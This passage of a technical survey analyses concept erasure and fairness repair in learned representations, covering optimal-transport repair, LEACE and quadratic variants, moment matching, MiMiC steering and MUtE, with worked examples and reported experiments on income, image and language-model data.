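The set of vectors where the women's density is higher than the men's attains this minimum. Randomizing doesn't help, because a randomized classifier's error is an average of the errors of deterministic ones. The minimum is taken over every possible classifier, including ones that no one could compute, so a restricted family, such as linear probes or networks of a given size, can have a higher minimum error but not a lower one.

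After exact total repair, the two groups have the same distribution, so TV is zero and every classifier that predicts group membership from the repaired data has a balanced error rate of one half. Repair also provides a stronger form of statistical parity than linear erasure does, because every score computed from the repaired data has the same distribution in both groups, and any cutoff therefore selects the same share of each. The guarantee also covers decisions nobody anticipated at the time of the repair, as long as they use only the repaired data.

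If the two groups' distributions are close but not equal, the guarantee weakens gradually. For any decision, the groups' selection rates differ by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions. So if a decision selects a share a of the minority, the ratio of the minority's selection rate to the majority's is at least a/(a + TV). At a TV of 0.1, this lower bound is 0.8 for a decision that selects 40% of the minority, but only 0.29 for one that selects 4%.

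Overall parity doesn't mean that people with the same true outcome get the same treatment. Suppose the outcome is earning more than $50,000 a year, and that more men than women do. Each group's repaired vectors then combine those of its high and low earners, in proportions that differ between women and men. If high earners had the same distribution in both groups, and low earners did too, the overall distributions could match only if high and low earners had the same distribution as each other. The repaired vectors then couldn't help predict income. So if they do help predict it, they must differ between women and men in the same income group. An observer who knows someone's income can use this difference to guess their gender. He et al. found a similar conflict for linear erasure, and matching whole distributions doesn't avoid it.

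### What repair costs in accuracy

Any common target gives the same protection. Sending every vector to zero would work but make the data useless. The reason to use the barycenter is that it limits the loss of accuracy.

Let η₁(x) be the probability of a positive outcome, such as a high income, for a woman with attributes x, and η₀(x) the same for a man. Del Barrio and colleagues assume that both functions are Lipschitz with constant K, so that moving x by a distance d changes the probability by at most Kd. They compare the best classifier on the repaired data with the best classifier that sees the original data and the group. For a target distribution ν, their theorem bounds the increase in the error rate by

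2√2 · K · √[(1 − p)W₂²(ν₀, ν) + pW₂²(ν₁, ν)]

The best classifier predicts a positive outcome when its probability is above one half. Moving a person's vector changes this prediction only if the probability crosses one half. The original probability was then within Kd of one half, so the changed prediction adds at most 2Kd to the chance of an error. Averaging over everyone bounds the added error in terms of how far the repair moves people, and standard inequalities complete the proof.

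The quantity under the root is exactly what the barycenter minimizes. At the barycenter, the bound becomes

2√2 · K · √[p(1 − p)] · W₂(ν₀, ν₁)

(The paper prints this last expression without the square root and with a smaller constant, which looks like an algebra error.) The bound can be very loose. For the SAT scores, W₂ is about 158 points. If each extra point raised the chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the groups were equal in size, the bound would allow 22 percentage points of extra error.

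The bound also leaves out the loss from hiding people's group, covering only the damage from moving their vectors. The rule that the proof applies to the repaired data still uses the group, because it compares η₁ with one half for women and η₀ with one half for men. Suppose the outcome is the group, and the attributes are unrelated to it. The data then need no repair, so W₂ is zero and the bound implies no loss. But a classifier given the group is always right, while one given only the attributes can do no better than guess. The bound does hold for a classifier that isn't given the group if η₀ and η₁ are the same function, meaning that the group adds nothing once the attributes are known. Giving the classifier the group would avoid the omitted loss, but then nothing would guarantee parity.

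Minimizing an upper bound is also a rather weak reason to choose a target, and del Barrio and colleagues say that their bound only gives guidelines. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, prove a firmer result for numerical predictions under squared error. They apply the repair to the predictions instead of the inputs, starting from the best prediction for each person given the attributes and the group. If these predictions have a density within each group, the smallest possible increase in mean squared error under parity is exactly the weighted average of the squared Wasserstein distances from the group distributions to their barycenter. For example, suppose the predicted salaries of two equally large groups have distributions of the same shape, $10,000 apart. The best fair predictor raises every prediction in the lower group by $5,000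 and reduces every prediction in the higher group by $5,000, which adds 25 million squared dollars to the mean squared error. *Fair regression with Wasserstein barycenters* (2020) identifies the same optimum. Both results concern a single output for a single task, so neither shows that the barycenter is the best target for a representation that many later computations will use.

### Why going part of the way can guarantee nothing

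Because total repair can cost accuracy, Feldman and colleagues also propose stopping early. Their geometric repair moves each vector a fraction λ of the way to its destination:

(1 − λ)x + λT(x)

where T is now the map from the person's own group to the common target. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and λ = 1 is total repair. The Wasserstein distance between the groups shrinks in proportion, to 1 − λ times its original value. It would be natural to expect the group to become harder to predict at a similar rate. Feldman and colleagues didn't prove this, and for a variant that moves people by rank they left it as a conjecture that fairness increases with λ.

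Del Barrio and colleagues give an example in which geometric repair leaves two groups completely separate until the repair is nearly complete. One group's values are uniform between K and K + 1, and the other's are uniform between −K − 1 and −K, where K is a position rather than the Lipschitz constant. With K = 5, the first group lies between 5 and 6 and the second between −6 and −5. If the groups are equal in size, the barycenter is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, so total repair shifts the first group down by 5.5 and the second up by 5.5.

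Now move everyone 90% of the way, a shift of 4.95. The first group lies between 0.05 and 1.05, and the second between −1.05 and −0.05. The groups still don't overlap, and the sign of the value gives away everyone's group. For general K and λ, the total variation distance is

min(1, (1 − λ)(2K + 1))

With K = 5, the total variation distance between the groups stays at 1 until λ passes 10/11, or about 91%. At λ = 95% it is 0.55, so the best probe can still reach 77.5% balanced accuracy. With K = 50, the groups remain perfectly separable until λ passes 99%. Because K can be arbitrarily large, geometric repair guarantees nothing about the best probe unless the repair is total.

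A partial repair of this kind doesn't provide linear guardedness, because it only multiplies the difference between the two means by 1 − λ, so the means still differ. In the example, a linear probe with its cutoff at zero makes no mistakes. Linear erasure usually offers the weaker guarantee, but it would have done better here.

Del Barrio and colleagues instead propose random repair, which uses the same destinations but moves each person's vector all the way with probability λ and otherwise leaves it where it was. Each group's distribution is then a mixture of the common target, with weight λ, and the group's original distribution, with weight 1 − λ. The common part cancels, so the total variation distance between the groups is 1 − λ times its original value. At λ = 0.9 it can't exceed 0.1, whatever the original distributions were. By the identity above, no classifier then has a balanced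 error rate below 45%, or a balanced accuracy above 55%.

The cap is an average over people, so it doesn't show how unevenly random repair protects them. With K = 5 and λ = 0.9, nine people in ten get values near zero, which reveal nothing about their group. The tenth keeps a value near 5.5 or −5.5, which reveals their group with certainty. For equally large groups, the mutual information is 0.1 bits. If each person's value instead gave odds of 55 to 45 for one group or the other, the best balanced accuracy would still be 55%, but the mutual information would be only about 0.007 bits. The cap also applies to one draw per person. If a system made a new random draw every time it processed the same person's record, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten copies was unrepaired.

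Later work looks for other partial repairs that control the relevant quantity, total variation distance. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) relaxes the requirement of total repair by a set tolerance and uses that tolerance to bound the distance.

### A small Wasserstein distance does not bound recovery

Geometric repair fails because it reduces the Wasserstein distance, while recovery depends on total variation. The Wasserstein distance measures how far points have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and total variation measures how little the distributions overlap. If every man's value is exactly 0 and every woman's is exactly 0.001, the Wasserstein distance is 0.001 and the total variation distance is 1. Dividing all the values in a dataset by 1,000 divides the Wasserstein distance by 1,000 but doesn't change total variation,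 so the best probe's accuracy stays the same.

A small Wasserstein distance does protect against an observer who responds gradually. If a classifier's probability of accepting a person changes by at most L when that person's value changes by one unit, the groups' acceptance rates differ by at most L times W₂. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) contrasts an early bound of this type, by Dwork and colleagues in 2012, with the total variation bound, which holds for all classifiers. In the uniform example at λ = 0.9, the Wasserstein distance is 1.1, so a classifier with L = 0.1 has a gap of at most 0.11. A cutoff at zero has a gap of 1, and the bound doesn't apply to it because its acceptance probability jumps. Later computations in a neural network need not be gradual, since a layer with large weights can magnify a tiny difference until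 the next layer can easily use it.

Under further assumptions, a small Wasserstein distance does imply a small total variation distance. *Rate estimates for weighted total variation norm in terms of Wasserstein distances* (2025) derives such bounds for distributions that are smooth enough and have enough finite moments. Smoothness rules out sharp spikes like those at 0 and 0.001. But a Wasserstein distance alone doesn't show that the distributions are smooth, and without smoothness it doesn't limit how accurate the best probe can be.

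### The income data

Del Barrio and colleagues tested their repairs on the Adult Income data, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 27,325 people, using age, education level, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. They then repaired the attributes of 2,500 other people and ran the same two classifiers on them without retraining. The table gives the error in predicting income and the ratio of women's rate of positive predictions to men's.

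| Classifier | Test data | Error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Original | 20.64% | 0.496 |
| Logistic regression | Each attribute repaired separately | 21.32% | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | Total repair | 20.77% | 1 |
| Random forest | Original | 16.80% | 0.484 |
| Random forest | Each attribute repaired separately | 21.52% | 1.091 |
| Random forest | Total repair | 20.45% | 1 |

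Total repair brought both classifiers from a ratio of about one half to exactly 1. It barely raised the logistic regression's error, but it raised the random forest's by 3.65 percentage points, which removed nearly all of its advantage over the simpler model. Repairing the attributes one at a time was less accurate and missed parity, as one would expect when the attributes are related differently in the two groups. The exact ratio of 1 isn't independent evidence, because the procedure makes the two repaired samples identical and any classifier would score 1 on them. The confidence intervals are more informative about the population, and the random forest's runs from 0.886 to 1.114.

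Random and geometric partial repair differed less than the uniform example might suggest. For the logistic regression, bringing the confidence interval for the ratio up to 0.8 took a random repair of 30%, with an error of 20.68%, or a geometric repair of 55%, with an error of 21.36%. The random forest needed a 50% repair under either method, with errors of 19.27% for random and 20.76% for geometric. For larger amounts of repair, the forest's ratio was better under the geometric method. So on real data, moving people partway can make decisions noticeably more equal, even though nothing guarantees it. But these classifiers predicted income, and the experiment didn't include a probe trained to recover gender from partly repaired data, which is the case the worst-case argument covers.

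Repair also lowers accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. Feldman and colleagues repaired each attribute separately and measured balanced accuracy on the task itself. On the income data, full repair for gender lowered it only from about 74% to 72%. Repairing for gender and race together lowered it about as much as repairing for whichever of the two lowered it more alone. On a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, repairing for age, with applicants divided at 25, lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is chance. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the credit decisions in the data are responsible, because other fairness methods lose accuracy on them in the same way.

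## What lies between matching averages and matching whole distributions?

Linear erasure matches the means of the classes, and total repair matches their whole distributions. Between these extremes, an eraser can match only some statistics, such as means and covariances. Matching more statistics prevents a larger family of probes from recovering the concept.

### Two classes in the plane

Take two equally common Gaussian classes of vectors in the plane. The narrow class has mean (−1, 0) and covariance diag(1, 1), so its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The wide class has mean (1, 0) and covariance diag(1, 9), so its second coordinate has standard deviation 3 instead of 1.

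The means differ only in the first coordinate, so LEACE sets that coordinate to zero and leaves the second unchanged. Direction ablation does the same here. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two methods always coincide on standardized data, where every direction has mean zero and variance one. The first coordinate has an overall variance of 2, half within the classes and half between them, so the mean squared edit is 2. Both means are now at the origin, and a logistic regression fitted to the result gives every vector even odds, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

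But the second coordinate still has a different spread in each class, so a value far from zero probably comes from the wide class. The best cutoff on its absolute value is about 1.57. 88% of the narrow class falls below this cutoff and 60% of the wide class falls above it, for a balanced accuracy of 74%. Even a linear rule that calls a vector "wide" only when the coordinate is above 1.57 reaches 62%. The guarantee still holds because it concerns expected convex loss, not accuracy.

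Total repair instead moves both classes to their barycenter, a Gaussian with mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(1, 4). It shifts the narrow class right by 1 and doubles its second coordinate. It shifts the wide class left by 1 and multiplies its second coordinate by 2/3. The two classes then have the same distribution, so every probe scores 50%. In each class, the shift and the rescaling each add 1 to the mean squared edit, for a total of 2, the same as for LEACE.

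LEACE and the transport map make equally large edits, but only the transport map stops nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. It can do more because it uses each vector's class, whereas LEACE applies the same function to every vector. When labels are available, Oracle LEACE equalizes the means with an edit of size 1, by shifting each class's mean to the origin. The other 1 in the size of the transport map's edit comes from matching the variances.

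### Moments and polynomial probes

A moment of order n is the average of a product of n entries of the vector, with repeats allowed. The first-order moments are the means, and together with the second-order moments they determine the covariances. A polynomial probe of degree N scores a vector by a weighted sum of products of up to N entries, plus a constant, so a linear probe is a polynomial probe of degree 1.

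*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem about linear guardedness to polynomial probes. If all moments up to order N are the same in every class, no polynomial probe of degree N has a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess. The converse holds for cross-entropy. If no such probe has a lower expected cross-entropy loss than the best constant guess, all moments up to order N must be the same in every class.

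The proof applies the linear argument to a longer vector, which lists every product of up to N entries of the original. A polynomial probe is a linear probe on this list, and the mean of the list is the set of moments, so equal moments stop a polynomial probe for the same reason that equal means stop a linear one. In the example, the list for N = 2 includes the square of the second coordinate, which after LEACE averages 1 in the narrow class and 9 in the wide one. A quadratic probe can use this difference.

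The number of moments grows quickly with their order. A BERT representation with 768 entries has 295,296 different second-order moments and about 76 million third-order moments.

If the vectors are bounded, matching the moments of every order makes the distributions identical, which is distributional erasure. But matching only finitely many moments guarantees nothing about total variation distance. For every N, some distribution on finitely many points has the same first N moments as a Gaussian. A Gaussian sample lands on those points with probability zero, so the total variation distance is 1, and a probe that checks whether a sample is one of those points is always right. Geometric repair also guarantees nothing about total variation distance.

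### The transport map between Gaussians

A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so for Gaussian classes the scale effectively ends at order two. Let class i have mean mᵢ and covariance Σᵢ, and let the target have mean m̄ and covariance S. The optimal transport map is

Tᵢ(x) = m̄ + Aᵢ(x − mᵢ), where Aᵢ = Σᵢ^(−1/2) (Σᵢ^(1/2) S Σᵢ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σᵢ^(−1/2)

Multiplying out gives AᵢΣᵢAᵢ = S, so the map produces the right covariance. Other matrices do this too, but only Aᵢ is symmetric and positive definite. The map is therefore the gradient of a convex function, which makes it optimal by Brenier's theorem.

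The barycenter's mean is the average of the class means, weighted by the classes' shares λᵢ. Its covariance is the only positive definite matrix S that satisfies

S = Σᵢ λᵢ (S^(1/2) Σᵢ S^(1/2))^(1/2)

where the first Σᵢ on the right is a sum over classes and the second is the covariance of class i. To see where the equation comes from, take a point of the barycenter and the points it corresponds to in each class. If their weighted average were somewhere else, moving the barycenter's point there would reduce the total squared distance. The maps from the barycenter to the classes must therefore average to the identity, and writing this out gives the equation. Because S appears on both sides, one usually solves it by iteration. In the example, the entry for the second coordinate is 4, and the two terms are √(2 · 1 · 2) = 2 and √(2 · 9 · 2) = 6, which do average to 4. Averaging the two variances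 directly would have given 5, and a larger edit.

*Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) also treats numerical concepts. If the concept and the data are jointly Gaussian, the barycenter solution is the residual from a linear regression of the data on the concept, apart from a constant. *LEACE* shows that Oracle LEACE computes the same residual. In this case, matching averages also matches whole distributions, because the concept shifts only the mean of the data. The same is true of classes whose distributions differ only in their means. Even ordinary LEACE then gives full distributional erasure, since an affine map that makes the class means equal also makes the class distributions identical.

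### Quadratic LEACE

Real representations aren't Gaussian, but one can still apply the Gaussian map using their means and covariances. Quirke and Belrose call this eraser quadratic LEACE, or QLEACE. They prove that it makes the smallest mean squared edit that equalizes means and covariances, whatever the shapes of the classes, as long as the covariances have full rank. The proof relies on the known result that transport between two distributions requires a mean squared edit at least as large as optimal transport between Gaussians with the same means and covariances.

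On non-Gaussian data, though, QLEACE guards only against quadratic probes. Suppose the wide class's second coordinate is always 3 or −3, with equal probability. Its variance is still 9, so the map still multiplies it by 2/3, giving 2 or −2. The narrow class's second coordinate becomes Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2. The means and covariances match, but the fourth-degree polynomial (x₂² − 4)² is zero for the whole wide class and positive for the narrow one. Even a cutoff on x₂² reaches a balanced accuracy of 84%, because matching second moments protects against quadratic probes only in expected loss.

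Using labels creates a worse problem. The data-processing inequality rules out adding information about the class with a function of the representation alone, but not with a function that also takes the label. Suppose the second coordinate of the original Gaussian example had been rounded to whole numbers. QLEACE, refitted to the rounded data, multiplies that coordinate by about 1.95 in the narrow class and about 0.67 in the wide class. The variances then match exactly, but the classes lie on different grids that meet only at zero. A probe that recognizes the grids has a balanced accuracy of 93% from this coordinate alone, compared with 74% before the erasure.

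Digital images consist of such whole numbers, which also have a fixed range. Quirke and Belrose attribute the risk to this range. The possible pixel values fill a box, and each class's map turns that box into a slanted one with its own shape, which a sufficiently flexible network might learn to recognize.

### Erasing without the label

To avoid adding information, Quirke and Belrose also derive an approximate label-free version, ALF-QLEACE, which applies the same transformation to every example. It first applies LEACE, then compares each class's covariance with the average over classes, finds the direction in which any class deviates most, and projects that direction out. It then recomputes the covariances and repeats the comparison and projection as many times as the user chooses.

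This gives up the exact guarantee against quadratic probes. A single linear map can't stretch one class while shrinking another, so the method can only delete directions in which the spreads differ, and some difference may remain in the directions it keeps. In the example in the plane, LEACE has already deleted the first coordinate, so the method must either delete the second and leave nothing, or keep it and let a probe score 74%.

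A third method edits the dataset directly. An optimizer adjusts the pixels to bring the class means and covariances together, with a penalty for moving away from the original images, and keeps every pixel within its valid range. The edited images are easy for a person to recognize. But the procedure doesn't produce an eraser that can be applied to new images, and because the edits depend on the labels, the data-processing inequality again doesn't rule out that they add information about the labels.

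### The image experiments

Earlier work suggested that neural networks learn from the means and covariances of their training data before they use more complicated statistics. Quirke and Belrose therefore erased information about each image's class from these statistics and tested whether networks could still learn to predict the class.

They used three image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFARNet contain small pictures of objects such as ships, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. They trained fully connected networks (MLPs) and small convolutional networks (LeNets) on all three. They also trained two modern architectures on CIFAR-10, the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and the transformer Swin V2. They varied the networks' width and depth and averaged the results over five random seeds.

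They measured how hard the data were to learn by plotting validation loss against the amount of training data and taking the area under the curve. This area, called the prequential description length, is large when a network needs many examples to predict well.

LEACE raised both the description length and the final loss in every architecture. The effect varied little with width or depth, and widening networks beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 neurons didn't make the erased data easier to learn. The researchers scaled their training settings in a way that carries over to wider networks, so they suggest that LEACE would slow learning even in infinitely wide ones.

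QLEACE generally slowed the simpler networks even more. At first, it also slowed learning in ConvNeXt and Swin more than any other method did, but after about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. It also occurred in all the two- and three-layer MLPs on CIFARNet, so it doesn't require a modern architecture.

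The table gives the description lengths from another run on CIFAR-10, where the researchers first rescaled every pixel to have mean zero and variance one.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Pixel optimization | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

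By this measure, QLEACE made the images 60% harder for the MLP to learn and cut the difficulty for ConvNeXt to a third. For Swin, the slow start outweighed the later drop in loss. The evidence that LEACE slows learning is weaker for ConvNeXt than for the other networks, because LEACE raised its description length by only 0.11, which is within the reported error. The sudden drop in loss under QLEACE is consistent with the networks learning to use information the eraser had added, but the experiments don't identify what they used.

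The label-free results are harder to explain. Without the rescaling, ALF-QLEACE usually slowed learning less than LEACE did, even though LEACE is its first step. ALF-QLEACE can't add information about the class, so its later steps must have made the remaining information easier to use. Quirke and Belrose suspected that deleting the directions of highest variance acts as a kind of normalization. If so, rescaling the pixels beforehand should remove this effect, and it did for the MLP and LeNet but not for ConvNeXt. The Swin result is too noisy to tell. Optimizing the pixels never backfired, but on simpler networks it often slowed learning much less than QLEACE did. Quirke and Belrose conclude that practitioners should be cautious with all the quadratic methods and that LEACE is reliable for making a feature harder to learn.

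### Moving one class onto the other

Moments can also be matched by leaving one class where it is and moving the other onto it, rather than moving both to a target halfway between them. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) does this with toxic text. Moving the representations of toxic text to where those of harmless text lie should make a model's output less toxic. Only removing the information about whether a text is toxic wouldn't stop the model from generating toxic text, and might make it do so more often.

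The simplest map from Simai and colleagues adds the difference between the two class means to every vector in the class being moved. They prove that this is the smallest affine edit that equalizes the means, which justifies the common practice of steering a model by adding a fixed vector. This map is order one on the scale. Their other map, MiMiC, is order two because it also matches the covariances. It uses the matrix Aᵢ with the other class's covariance as the target, so for Gaussian classes it is the optimal transport map from one class to the other. They relate both maps to fairness repair and note that neither map guarantees protection against nonlinear probes.

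In the plane, moving the narrow class onto the wide one means shifting it by 2 and tripling its second coordinate. The mean squared edit is 8 for the narrow class and 0 for the wide one, or 4 on average, twice the average when both classes move to the barycenter. Either target leaves the two classes with identical distributions, so the choice makes no difference to a probe, but it can greatly affect what the model does next.

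Matching covariances also makes the average squared distance between vectors of the same class equal to the average between vectors of different classes, even when the data isn't Gaussian. Singh and colleagues checked this on the web biographies, where vectors originally tended to have neighbors of the same gender. After MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbors shared its gender, as expected by chance.

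The maps require a class label for each vector, so the researchers trained a small nonlinear classifier to predict gender, which it did with 96.8% accuracy, and moved the vectors it labeled male. They then trained a job classifier and measured the typical size of its gender gap across jobs. For BERT, the gap fell from 0.155 to 0.141 with matched means and to 0.093 with matched covariances as well, while the job classifier's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.5%. For GPT-2, matching the means reduced the gap from 0.168 to 0.094, and also matching the covariances reduced it to 0.070. In a test on the dialect of tweets, the two maps did about equally well. The gain from matching covariances as well as means appears to depend on the model and the concept.

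For toxicity, they applied the maps while GPT-2 was generating text, moving a vector whenever it was closer to the toxic mean. The share of completions rated toxic by an automatic classifier fell from 25% to 16% with matched means and to 9% with matched covariances. The text also became less fluent, as its perplexity under a larger model rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7, respectively.

### How much remains in language models

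Those experiments mostly measured behavior. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured recovery at successive points on the scale. They took representations from the middle layers of thirteen language models and erased three concepts: gender in biographies, sycophancy, and whether a response is safe. After each stage, they trained a new nonlinear probe and recorded how much more accurate it was than always guessing the more common class.

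After LEACE, the probe's advantage over guessing averaged 18.6 percentage points. Also projecting out the two directions in which the class covariances differed most reduced it to 8.9 points. Only a further nonlinear stage brought it to about zero. That stage repeatedly trains a probe and moves each vector to weaken the signal the probe found, while keeping the vector close to where natural representations lie. Results varied widely by concept. The first two stages removed nearly all of the advantage for sycophancy, leaving the probe at 56.3% accuracy against 56.0% for guessing, but they left an advantage of 14.8 points for gender and 11.5 for safety.

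The remaining 8.9 points may reflect covariance differences as well as higher-order ones, because projecting out two directions leaves any covariance differences in the others. Avitan and colleagues report that removing more directions didn't help, so higher-order differences probably account for much of the remainder. They didn't try to match higher moments, which they consider too unstable to estimate from about 7,000 examples. The final figure of zero was measured with one small probe, and no theorem guarantees it.

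*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) tries to match whole distributions instead of a chosen set of moments. The method rotates all the vectors in the same way. Then, within each class, it takes each coordinate separately and replaces every value with the value of the same rank in a standard Gaussian. It repeats this with new rotations. The first round mostly aligns the class centers, and later rounds correct the remaining differences in shape. If the correct class were always available, every class would approach the same standard Gaussian. In use, the method has to rely on a classifier's predictions, and each wrong prediction sends a vector through the map for another class, so the distributions no longer match exactly.

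## What weakens the distributional guarantee in practice?

After total repair, no probe can beat chance if the repair uses each example's true class and the exact distributions of both classes. In practice, some labels are wrong or must be guessed by a classifier, and the distributions have to be estimated from a sample. Even a perfect eraser must also remove some information besides the concept's label. Several recent methods train an eraser that doesn't need the label, but no proof shows that a trained eraser's output is independent of the concept.

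### Wrong labels

Suppose the transport maps for women and men are both exactly right, so that each sends its class to the target distribution ν. Now let each label be wrong with probability e, regardless of the vector it belongs to. A share 1 − e of the women go through the women's map and end up distributed as ν. The others go through the men's map and end up with some other distribution, ρ₁. The same happens to the men, with ρ₀ in place of ρ₁:

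women: (1 − e)ν + eρ₁

men: (1 − e)ν + eρ₀

The common part cancels, so the total variation distance between the repaired classes is e · TV(ρ₀, ρ₁), which is at most e. The best probe's balanced accuracy is therefore at most 50% + e/2, or 52% if 4% of the labels are wrong.

As with random repair, this limit is an average over people, and the mislabeled ones can be fully exposed. In the earlier example, one group has values between 5 and 6 and the other between −6 and −5. The correct repair shifts the first group down by 5.5. A mislabeled member of that group moves up by 5.5 instead and lands between 10.5 and 11.5, where everyone belongs to the first group. The total variation distance here is exactly e.

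The bound doubles if the same faulty labels were also used to fit the maps. The maps then equalize the recorded classes, each of which contains a share e of the other group. For equally large groups, a similar calculation shows that the total variation distance is at most 2e, and the two separated groups reach this limit. The mislabeled members of each recorded class lie at one extreme, and the map sends them to the same extreme of the target. As a result, the top share e of the target contains only members of the first group, and the bottom share e contains only members of the second.

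### When a classifier chooses the map

The class is often unknown when the eraser is used, so a classifier has to choose the map. Its errors aren't random, because the women it sends through the men's map are the ones whose vectors look like men's. If the maps are exact, using predicted classes instead of true ones changes the output only for misclassified examples. The total variation distance between each repaired class and ν is then at most the classifier's error rate on that class, and the distance between the two repaired classes is at most the sum of the two error rates.

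A classifier's errors can leave the concept easier to recover than random errors at the same rate, because they depend on the values being repaired. Suppose the men's values are normally distributed around −1 and the women's around 1, both with standard deviation 1. The best classifier predicts the class from the sign of the value and gets 16% of each class wrong. The correct repair shifts the men up by 1 and the women down by 1. If 16% of the labels were wrong at random, the best probe on the repaired values would have a balanced accuracy of 58%. When the classifier's predictions determine the shifts, the best probe reaches 64%. The women who should have landed below −1 all have negative values, so they are classified as men and shifted up instead. Likewise, the men who should have landed above 1 are shifted down. The correctly repaired parts of the two classes therefore have different distributions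 and no longer cancel when the classes are compared.

Taking the absolute value of the original numbers would have made the two classes identical without using labels, because their distributions are mirror images. So the lack of labels alone doesn't rule out independence. The problem is using two maps that each require knowing the class.

Saillenfest analyzes this problem for MUtE, which repeatedly rotates the vectors and reshapes each coordinate into a standard Gaussian. The analysis tracks each class's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Gaussian, a measure of difference that is zero only when the distributions coincide. With correct choices, every round reduces the divergence or leaves it unchanged. Wrong choices add back a term

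Eᵢ = E[Σ_d log(p_{i,d}(x_d) / p_{k(x),d}(x_d))]

where p_{i,d} is the density of coordinate d in the true class i, and k(x) is the class that the classifier chose. Correctly classified examples contribute nothing. A misclassified example contributes a lot if it lies where the chosen class has almost no data, and the term is infinite if the chosen class has density zero there. MUtE therefore never lets an estimated density fall below 10⁻¹⁰, which keeps Eᵢ below a bound of order −εᵢD log(10⁻¹⁰), where εᵢ is the error rate and D the number of coordinates.

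This bound is too large to be useful. For BERT's 768 coordinates and an error rate of 0.6%, it is about 106 nats per round, but the standard inequality between divergence and total variation gives no information once the divergence reaches 2 nats. The formula for Eᵢ is also incomplete. In the example with the two normal distributions, it gives −0.17 nats, which would leave the repaired class with an impossible negative divergence. The derivation omits the case where the right and wrong maps send different vectors to the same place. Correcting this adds at most 0.69 nats for two classes, which hardly affects the bound, but contrary to the paper, Eᵢ isn't always positive.

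MUtE does much better in experiments than this analysis guarantees, probably because each round fits its maps to the vectors produced by earlier rounds, including their errors. In Saillenfest's tests on two synthetic datasets, a probe's accuracy fell from 94% and 81% to chance after twenty rounds, although the misclassified points left visible artifacts. On the biographies, a probe's accuracy fell to 53.2%, about the share of the larger class. On tweets labeled by dialect, it fell to 50.2%, from 88% for an ordinary probe before erasure. Using one exact map per class, chosen by a classifier with that probe's error rate, could have left accuracy as high as 62%. However, Saillenfest kept adding rounds until a validation probe reached the majority rate, which took 70 rounds for the biographies and 150 for the tweets, so a chance-level score from a similar probe is partly a result of that stopping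 rule.

### Repairing a sample

Even with perfect labels, one has to estimate the transport maps from a sample. If the sample's two groups differ in size, they can't be paired one to one, and the optimal plan matches some people to several others. Del Barrio and colleagues consider either moving each person's point to a single place, such as the average of its destinations, or splitting its mass among them.

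Suppose two women have the values 0 and 12, and three men have 0, 6 and 12. Each woman carries half of her group's mass and each man a third of his. Matching by rank pairs the woman at 0 with the man at 0 and with half of the man at 6. The woman at 12 gets the other half and the man at 12. If the target weights the groups equally, every matched pair moves to its midpoint:

| Woman | Man | Mass | Midpoint |
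|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 1/6 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 1/6 | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 1/3 | 12 |

If the mass is split, both groups end up with exactly the distribution in the last two columns. This always works, because each row of the plan puts the same mass from both groups at the same point. If each person goes to a single point instead, the women land on 1 and 11 while the men stay at 0, 6 and 12. The repaired samples then have no value in common, so the total variation distance between them rises from 1/3 before the repair to 1.

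Splitting turns one person into several weighted copies, and a classifier may accept some and reject others. A system could draw one copy at random, but then the samples match only on average. With groups of equal size, a one-to-one plan exists and the two methods agree.

Equalizing the samples doesn't equalize the populations. The transport plan covers only the sampled applicants, not new ones, and the sample may represent the population poorly. In d dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of size n and its population typically shrinks only like n^(−1/d) for large d, so halving it takes about 2^d times as much data. The distance would shrink faster if representations vary mainly along far fewer than d directions, which they may, but even a small Wasserstein distance wouldn't limit how well the best probe could recover the concept.

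MUtE doesn't pair sample points. It stores a histogram for every coordinate, class and round, and these define a map for any new vector. Saillenfest fitted it on about 256,000 biographies and measured the 53.2% on about 98,000 others. Processing those others took 19 seconds with the map and 2 seconds with a neural network trained to imitate it. The network doesn't choose between two explicit maps, and a profession classifier performed about as well on its output. But on new data, the method loses the exact match that splitting achieves on the sample, and it uses a guessed class instead of the known one.

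The sample also has to resemble the data that the eraser will be used on. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* tests this on tweets by skewing the sample, for instance so that 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English. As the skew increased, the eraser lost more accuracy in predicting sentiment for the same protection against recovering dialect. The paper attributes this to a biased estimate of how strongly the representation depends on dialect. Some of the loss would occur even with a perfect estimate, because sentiment predicts dialect in the skewed data.

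### How much information perfect erasure must lose

Let R be the erased vector, computed from X without the label. The limit mentioned earlier, that R can retain at most H(X | Z) bits about X, follows in one line. Once X is known, the concept Z says nothing more about R, so

I(R; X) = I(R; X, Z) = I(R; Z) + I(R; X | Z)

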